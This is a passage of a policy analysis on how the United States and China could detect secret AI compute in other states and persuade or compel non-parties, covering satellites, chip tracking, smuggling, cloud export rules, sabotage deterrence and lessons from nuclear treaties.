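The United States and China could probably find a large data centre in any country, but without that country's help they could seldom tell what its chips were computing. Satellite detection becomes unreliable for sites with fewer than about 10,000 advanced chips. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given capability, so dangerous development is becoming possible at smaller sites.

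### What satellites can see

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the cooling equipment makes large sites easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how this evidence fades as a site shrinks. They counted in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip:

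- A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It can fit into 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have such equipment.
- A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning.

The 10,000 figure rests largely on one image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. In its test sample, the classifier found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies have better images and may do better.

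A large data centre's power supply could also help reveal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as a very large data centre. A determined government could avoid the grid, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. A large, steady load is also weak evidence of AI development by itself, because some American cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 MW.

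Finding a data centre does not reveal who is using it. AI companies rent compute from data centre owners, and these arrangements are sometimes secret, as Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

### Records and people

Investigators can trace more AI chips through sales records than through satellite imagery. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It located the sites of only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

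New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates nearly all of them, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. With help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the parties could therefore track chips from the factory to the buyer, even if the buyer's government refused to cooperate. This method also works for chips that go to small sites, because tracking starts at the factory. It works less well for chips sold before tracking began.

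Cloud companies' records could show who rents chips and how many. Washington could require American companies, which own most of the world's compute, to identify large customers, including those using their data centres abroad. It has much less power over a cloud company owned in Malaysia or the UAE.

Researchers can also reveal a secret project when they relocate or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Today, a group of experienced AI researchers who moved to one country and stopped publishing might attract similar attention. A lack of publications is a weaker clue in AI, because companies already keep many results secret for commercial reasons.

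Spies, defectors and intercepted messages might reveal a project's purpose, which satellite images cannot show. But governments rarely publish such evidence, and other states may not believe it. Much of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons that the United States presented to the Security Council in 2003 was wrong.

### What needs the host's consent

Inspectors usually need access to the site to learn what chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) similarly compares a combination of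 imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up, so one method can catch what another misses.

A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), describes how a monitoring device might work. Network taps on every cable in and out of a data centre would compute a short digital fingerprint of all the data passing through. An auditor could later ask for some of the original data and check it against the fingerprint in a facility designed to keep it confidential. The aim is to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. The scheme depends on the host letting outsiders tap its cables and on those outsiders knowing about every cable.

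| Method | Whose consent it needs | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody's | Large sites, but not their work |
| Spies, defectors, intercepted messages | Nobody's | Possibly a project's purpose |
| Chip production and sales records | Chipmakers or their governments | Who bought new chips |
| Cloud records | The cloud company or its government | Who rents chips, and how many |
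| Flights over the site | The host's, unless covert | More detail than satellites, but only of the exterior |
| Electricity records | The host's or its power company's | Steady loads that might be data centres |
| Inspectors, cameras, network taps | The host's | What the chips are computing |

If Russia refused all inspection, the parties would have to rely on the methods in the first four rows of the table. They could also use cloud records, but only where a foreign company rented out the chips.

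### How quickly the requirement falls

Many proposed agreements set a limit on the number of operations in a training run. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁶ operations and a state has 10,000 chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40% of that on useful work, then in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) they supply:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

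That is about a third of what the capability needs. If better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, the same chips will be enough after about a year. Even without better methods, a state could meet the requirement by running the chips for 290 days instead of 100.

How fast the requirement falls is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold annual reduction, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025.

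A lower figure comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If these gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 chips are enough after | 1,000 chips are enough after |
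|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 20 months | 5.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | 12 months | 3.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | 12 months | 3.1 years |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| Hypothetical faster rate | 10-fold | 6 months | 1.5 years |

Three- to fourfold is the best-supported range for large models. Patel and Han's runs were small, using at most 10¹⁹ operations, and Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. For the same reason, the table's times for 1,000 chips may be somewhat too short.

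The faster rate is included because progress may have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analyses figures that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of its training, so lower is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

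Loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, so this does not mean that compute requirements are falling seven times as fast. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. That fits the data well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

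Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. METR's analysis therefore gives reason to doubt that the older estimates still hold, but it does not provide a new estimate.

Even if the number of chips needed falls only threefold a year, detection would become much harder. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations now takes about 29,000 chips, which a satellite would probably reveal. Matching that run would take fewer than 10,000 chips in a year and about 1,100 in three years, few enough to cool with equipment like a supermarket's. At that rate, even Yandex's ageing Chervonenkis supercomputer would be powerful enough in under four years.

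More states would therefore matter to the agreement each year even if none of them bought more chips, and they are buying more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030.

The parties could lower the limit on training runs every year, but they would then have to watch many more sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* already proposes to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and fewer than 300 H100s could complete a run of that size in 100 days. The parties could not enforce that limit with satellites, so they would have to track chips.

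Another option is to slow the spread of better methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that if companies stop training stronger models but continue their research, they will accumulate unused improvements that others could steal. A US–China limit on training could therefore help a non-party with few chips, unless it also restricted research or protected the results. A limit on research would be much harder to verify than a limit on training, because a new method can fit in a short document.

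### Smuggled chips

Tracking chips helps only if they stay where the seller thinks they are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains the basis for its middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China. Public allegations, most of them unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000. Two cases account for most of that:

- American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, equal to about 141,000 H100s.
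- The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing chips may not all have gone to China.

The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that reporters and investigators detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a middle value of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate calculation based on the number of Chinese dealers and their sales gave a similar total. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

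Chip smuggling has continued. In September, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, mapped smuggling routes through universities and Southeast Asia. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that smugglers also supply Russia. There seems to be no comparable estimate of how many chips they have delivered there.

Smuggling on this scale would be more than enough for a secret project. One alleged case on Epoch AI's list involved about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, the whole stock in the example above. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often reconstruct earlier shipments, but a training run takes only a few months and might be over by then.

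### Rented chips and work moved abroad

A company can rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. As of April 2026, according to Epoch AI, American export controls generally allowed Chinese customers to do this, with some restrictions on the customers and their activities. Nobody appears to have published a total for this rented compute, but individual cases give some idea of the scale. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with a total of 60 hard drives of training data. Their company had rented about 300 servers there, which would normally hold some 2,400 Nvidia chips.

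Much larger facilities exist. Epoch AI lists DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia as the fifth-largest known AI data centre by power, at 473 MW, enough for roughly 360,000 H100s. The site's size is public, but knowing it does not reveal what each customer does there.

A party to a US–China agreement could evade its own promise by using a site in a country outside the agreement. Suppose the agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations and a Chinese or American company wanted to carry one out. It could set up a subsidiary there, rent 30,000 chips through a reseller and send the training data on hard drives. About 100 days later, an engineer could carry the finished model's weights home the same way.

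Satellites would not help here, because the data centre is already publicly known. The evidence would be in rental contracts, payments and travel records, and the host would have a commercial reason to keep its customers' business private. The host government might not know what the customer was training. If the training were discovered, the party's government could say that a private company had acted on its own.

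The agreement could close part of this gap by covering each party's companies and citizens wherever they work. The parties could also require their own cloud companies to report any customer who rents more than a certain number of chips, and ask other hosts to do the same. A project split into small rentals from several resellers would still be hard to detect. The joint data centres that Dmitriev has been promoting would create the same problem in Russia, if anyone supplied the chips.

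### How large could a secret project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an undisguised site can mostly be detected if it has at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If a state actively hides its site, they cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Their rough upper bound for a hidden site is a million, the number of chips worldwide that may have no traceable owner, though a single project would be unlikely to hold them all. These estimates are based on public information, so they do not account for the capabilities of intelligence agencies.

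The AI Futures Project studied a more capable cheat, China. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China started a year before an agreement in 2029, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures assume that both governments are competent, and they do not count the chance of discovery after the agreement begins. The middle estimate is so large partly because the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by then in the scenario. The same percentages of today's stock would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents.

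These estimates suggest that a state could probably hide a few thousand chips easily and tens of thousands with great effort. Hiding hundreds of thousands would take resources like China's and some luck. Most non-parties would have more trouble getting the chips than hiding them. Russia has the territory, power plants and experience of secrecy, but few advanced chips. The United States approves chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so it knows roughly how many they have.

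A secret project would struggle to overtake American companies that were still advancing quickly, but it might overtake them during a long pause. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about six months, and 100,000 could complete one the size of Grok 4's in about five. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s.

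## How could other states be persuaded or compelled to follow the rules?

The United States and China could offer chips, models and technical help only to states that follow AI safety rules. This would probably work on countries that buy their chips legally, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It would work less well on Russia, because Western governments already refuse to sell it advanced chips and have little left to withhold. Sabotage or force could delay a Russian project but would risk war with a nuclear power.

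The table lists the main instruments, from mildest to most severe.

| Instrument | How it works | Who must cooperate | How Russia could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and chips | States that comply may buy them, and lose further supply if they stop complying | AI developers, chip sellers, export officials | Use free Chinese models |
| Technical help | Parties share tests, training and advice | Bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI | Take the help but refuse any limits |
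| Conditions on cloud services | Data centres check customers and turn some away | Data centre owners in many countries | Rent through foreign front companies |
| Trade penalties | Parties tax or ban a non-party's goods | The non-party's main customers | Sell more to China and India |
| Denial of chips | Parties stop sales of chips and chipmaking machines | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Smuggle chips, buy Chinese ones |
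| Sabotage | Hackers or agents damage a project | Intelligence agencies | Improve security, retaliate in kind |
| Force | Armed forces destroy a data centre | Possibly allies with bases nearby | Threaten nuclear retaliation |

### Chips and models as rewards

A supplier can use access to a technology to enforce rules only if it can end that access. Developers can cut off access to closed models but not to published weights. Chips fall in between, because a buyer keeps the ones it has but needs newer ones every few years to stay competitive, so the threat of ending future sales gives the supplier some leverage.

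The US government already attaches conditions to chip sales. When it let G42 and Humain buy Nvidia chips in November 2025, it required both companies to meet security and reporting standards. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, 2026) requires sellers to certify, among other things, that the chips fall below a performance limit and that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. A safety regime could use the same procedure to make buyers test their models or report accidents.

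Putin worries about depending on foreign technology, so Russia would be reluctant to buy it. A supply that is easier to cut off is more useful for enforcing a rule, but Russia will also be less willing to rely on it. Relief from sanctions would appeal to Russia more. But Western governments imposed those sanctions over Ukraine, and if they used sanctions relief to secure cooperation on AI, they would have less to offer for peace.

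Technical help suits states that are willing to follow the rules but lack the means. It would cost CAISI or UK AISI little to train another country's officials to test models. Russia has capable engineers and would benefit mainly from warnings about new kinds of attack, which it could accept without agreeing to any limits on its AI.

### Closing the cloud loophole

Until November 2026, American export controls treated renting a chip differently from buying one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

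A rule that took effect on November 19 closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies from countries under an American arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and Cuba are among them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A company counts as Russian if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Russia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that rules on buying chips already depended on where a company has its headquarters. A company headquartered in Moscow therefore cannot avoid those rules by opening an office in Dubai.

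Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in American chip rules. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s in one data centre or a group of linked data centres. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.2 in about five months, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them ten years. A developer that stayed below the threshold could therefore train a competent model but not a frontier one.

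The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged these countries to present a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips going elsewhere. American companies operating there are largely exempt.

Washington has no direct authority over a data centre owner in Malaysia, but that owner needs Nvidia chips and will want to keep its supplier. The owner must now look into who directly or indirectly owns its customers. A Russian company could evade this rule by hiding behind a foreign owner, spreading its work over unconnected data centres, or renting Chinese chips from a Chinese provider, so the rule would catch careless customers more reliably than it would catch a Russian intelligence agency.

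The rule is aimed mainly at China, which complicates its use in a US–China regime. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with Beijing, so it is discussing safety with China while restricting Chinese access to compute. Diplomacy can also weaken enforcement, and a state that expects enforcement to be delayed has less reason to fear the penalty. ABC News reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

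### Trade penalties

Parties could tax or ban a non-party's exports, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances with states outside it. A ban on Russian AI services would do Russia little harm, because its export income comes mainly from oil, gas, metals and grain. A broader ban would mostly duplicate existing Western sanctions.

Countries that still buy from Russia, above all China and India, hold the remaining leverage over it. The United States tried to use that leverage indirectly in August 2025, when Trump put an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. Indian refiners kept buying it for months. To use its own leverage, China would have to threaten a major energy supplier over an AI rule, which seems unlikely unless it felt directly endangered.

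### Who controls the supply of chips?

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. The main steps are these:

1. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading chips, largely with American software.
2. ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light. Tokyo Electron in Japan makes nearly all the equipment that coats silicon wafers for those machines.
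3. Japanese companies produce most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating itself.
4. TSMC fabricates the processors, mostly in Taiwan.
5. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-speed memory, and the American company Micron makes the rest. TSMC then joins memory and processors into finished chips.

If one of these suppliers stopped selling, customers would need years to replace it. ASML's machines also need regular servicing, so the Dutch government could in time hamper factories that already have them by blocking that servicing. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) calls ASML one of the key bottlenecks in chip fabrication. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, which is one reason Huawei makes so few AI chips.

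The United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, so it could in principle order the companies that make them to obey a US–China agreement. But its allies resist such control. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, in June 2026. That same week it was lobbying against a bill that would let Washington block some of ASML's sales to China, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). On November 30, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU had told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe.

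US allies now help keep the best chips and chipmaking machines away from China. Under a joint US–China regime, they would have to keep them away from non-parties, and China would almost certainly demand better access in return. Dutch and South Korean companies might welcome the Chinese sales, but Japan, which sees China as its main military threat, might not.

Beijing considers Taiwan a Chinese province and would object if it signed an agreement as a state, but no chip regime can work without the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The parties would probably have to bind the company through American export law or a separate commercial agreement. In either case, Taiwan's government would be carrying out rules it had no formal part in writing.

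### The pact among ten states

The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity in mid-November, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They all promised to protect AI technology that could give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. The South Korean news site iNews24 reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would sign a week later.

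The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It grew out of Pax Silica, which had 24 members by June and is not legally binding either, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026). The declaration could still help enforcement because Japan and South Korea now have regular meetings with Washington, where they could agree on common controls. Taiwan did not sign the declaration.

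China objected at once. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles. When a reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the coming summit, she replied only that the two sides were in touch about it, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Beijing evidently did not want to put the meeting at risk.

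*A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes the Chinese case at greater length. It argues that splitting supply chains raises costs and takes markets away from other countries' companies. It also calls the pact's principles feeble, citing a Spanish think tank's remark in January that Pax Silica had no mechanism to carry them out. The second complaint weakens the first, since a pact without a mechanism can do little damage. The cost argument would be stronger if the working groups produced real restrictions.

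The same complaint could be made against China if it and the United States denied chips to everyone who rejected their rules. Governments in Moscow, Delhi or Brasília would have good reason to call that a cartel of two, particularly if American and Chinese companies kept selling AI services to them. They might resent it less if the same limits applied to the United States and China.

### What still reached Russia after 2022

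Russia is the best available test of cutting off a state's chip supply, because the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all restricted chip exports to it after it invaded Ukraine. Russia still kept importing ordinary chips. The Kyiv School of Economics found that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", which include the electronics in missiles and drones. That was only about 10% less than before the sanctions. American officials said in 2024 that China had supplied about 90% of Russia's microelectronics in 2023.

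Sanctions made these goods more expensive. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of restricted goods sold from China to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. An army can afford the increase because a missile needs only a few dozen chips, most of them cheap.

AI training needs thousands of scarce and expensive chips, so denial is more likely to work for AI. Sberbank's managers have complained about a shortage of compute, which suggests that denial has worked to some extent. But emigration and a poor business climate have also held back Russian AI, so export controls are not solely responsible.

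The barrier could fail quickly. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Each such server normally holds eight top AI chips from Nvidia or AMD, so the shipments would have included nearly 8,900 chips, with roughly 18 times the computing power of the Chervonenkis supercomputer. A single operator who connected them could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about seven months. It is not publicly known who has the servers or whether anyone has connected them.

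This route used an open trade in India, which is friendly to both the United States and Russia. India has since signed the San Francisco Declaration, so the pact's members could reasonably ask it to close such routes. To limit Russia's compute, a regime would need the same cooperation from every country where dealers can buy servers.

### Would denial create new suppliers?

Export controls give the target country a strong reason to build its own chips. The Science and Technology Daily article cites a June Associated Press report that American controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow and weakened Nvidia's position in China. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they are allowed to buy, because they were trying to build their own. But he said they were "probably many years behind".

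Both can be right, because controls can keep China behind for some years while also leading it to stop needing foreign chips sooner. Huawei's small output supports Bessent's estimate for now.

Russia is far more likely to get good AI chips from China than to make them. In 2024 Russian engineers completed a domestic lithography machine for 350-nanometre circuits, a standard that the leading chipmakers reached in the mid-1990s. Chinese companies now want almost every AI chip that Huawei can produce, which leaves few for export. Once Huawei has chips to spare, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea will need Beijing's help to deny Russia compute.

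### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Researchers have drafted treaties that combine most of these instruments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival.

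Any state could join MIRI's agreement, but the United States and China would lead it through the executive council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, would have to keep them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers and cost about half a million dollars, so the rule would affect universities and medium-sized companies. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, but existing AI applications could stay in use.

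Parties to the agreement would keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from non-parties and could impose sanctions on them. As a last resort, a party could take "protective actions", ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes, against a dangerous project, even in a state that had never signed. Refusing to sign would therefore not leave Russia free to train whatever AI systems it liked, if the parties were willing to act.

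Russia would call such enforcement rule by force, and it would have a legal point because it would not have consented to the treaty. MIRI's researchers argue that one state's superintelligence would endanger everybody, so refusing to sign cannot protect a state's project from outside action. That argument is only as persuasive as the evidence of danger. A government that believes superintelligence will be harmless or is impossible will see an attack on a data centre as aggression.

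MIRI's researchers concede that their numerical limits are guesses and need further study. They would leave many details out of the main text, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves inspection arrangements to each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also expect governments to split the contents across several agreements. Splitting them might help with Russia, which could accept chip registration in one treaty while rejecting limits on research in another.

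### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival getting close to dominance through AI. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction.

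Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a threatened state would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It could move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to missile strikes. Unlike MIRI's agreement, MAIM needs no council, signatures or inspectors, so it could restrain Russia without its consent.

MAIM's worst weakness is the risk of escalation. Russia's nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical state or military sites if losing them would disrupt its nuclear forces. The Kremlin could say that a data centre used by the military was such a site. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence a promising strategy but warns that it would become more dangerous if good defences against hackers made data centres very hard to sabotage quietly, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain.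 The paper also expresses doubt that deterrence could do more than slow AI development.

A state could also blame the wrong culprit. Russian military hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted traces in their code that pointed to North Korea, which misled some analysts at first. Ordinary faults also interrupt training runs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours. A government could therefore overlook a real attack or, if it feared sabotage, mistake a fault for one.

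International law mostly prohibits MAIM's more violent options. The UN Charter bans the use or threat of force, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Russia could veto any authorisation against itself. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing a nuclear weapon, the Council unanimously condemned the attack. The law on cyber sabotage is less clear, but a group of legal experts convened at a NATO-accredited centre agreed that Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force.

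Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not calling for attacks, just as analysts of Mutual Assured Destruction were not calling for nuclear war. They argue that states already have the means and motive to sabotage one another's AI projects, so it is better to manage the danger. They suggest that governments make clear how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This is a fair answer to the charge of warmongering, but it does less to prevent mistaken blame, because knowing how a rival would escalate does not help a government identify who caused a failure.

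Russia might also gain more from MAIM than it would lose. It has few large AI projects for others to sabotage, and it has experienced hackers who could attack theirs. A government without a frontier model could threaten the American and Chinese data centres used for frontier models, even if Washington and Beijing had agreed with each other that the work was safe.

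## What happened when earlier agreements left major powers out?

Several arms control treaties did much good without France, China or other major powers. They worked best when outsiders could not undo the members' gains, and worst when an outsider built the weapons the members had given up. The treaty that protects the ozone layer eventually drew in every state because it made joining cheaper than staying out. But membership does not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union helped found the ban on biological weapons and secretly broke it for years.

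### Nuclear tests in the open air

The foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. By then the United States had carried out 331 atmospheric tests and the Soviet Union 221, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). France and China refused to sign. France wanted nuclear disarmament first, and both countries still needed tests to develop their weapons.

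France and China stayed out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France went on testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980, with more than 60 explosions between them. The two superpowers had already set off far more, so the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout even without these two countries. France stopped testing in the air after it had learned to test underground and after Australia and New Zealand had sued it at the International Court of Justice. Fallout adds up, so restraint by the biggest testers helped everyone. Restraint by the biggest AI developers would reduce AI-assisted fraud in the same way, but it would not offset a single published model that could help someone make a virus.

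The parties could easily detect outsiders' nuclear tests, since radioactive dust drifts around the world. The United States and Britain arranged for monitoring stations in Pakistan, South Africa, Australia and Fiji, among other places. Influencing the outsiders was harder. When the United States protested about a Chinese test in 1976, a Chinese diplomat replied that it "had no credentials" to complain, having done the same thing. Russia could give the same answer to an American complaint about a large training run.

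The superpowers also protected the treaty by keeping quiet about apparent breaches. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty prohibited. A leak from Nevada in December 1970 reached Canada and made front-page news, but Washington and Moscow usually avoided publicity under what a State Department document called a "gentleman's agreement". The United States and China could similarly use their incident channel to settle an AI accident privately, without informing a third country harmed by it.

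### Who could afford to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets members that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. All other members accept international inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. France and China had tested before the cutoff, so they gave up little by joining, though they waited until 1992. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by disarming. The same applied to Pakistan and Israel, and none of the three has joined. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, these three and North Korea, which joined but later left.

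Even with these gaps, nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only partly responsible, because American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany also gave them less reason to build a bomb.

States outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did some damage to the agreement. Most historians think China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, before China joined the treaty. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed, at Washington's urging, to trade with India even though India had never joined. India therefore received a benefit that other states had earned by forgoing nuclear weapons.

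The cut-off date is the part of this history most relevant to AI. If the United States and China let today's frontier developers continue and told everyone else to stop, France, the UAE and Russia would be in India's position.

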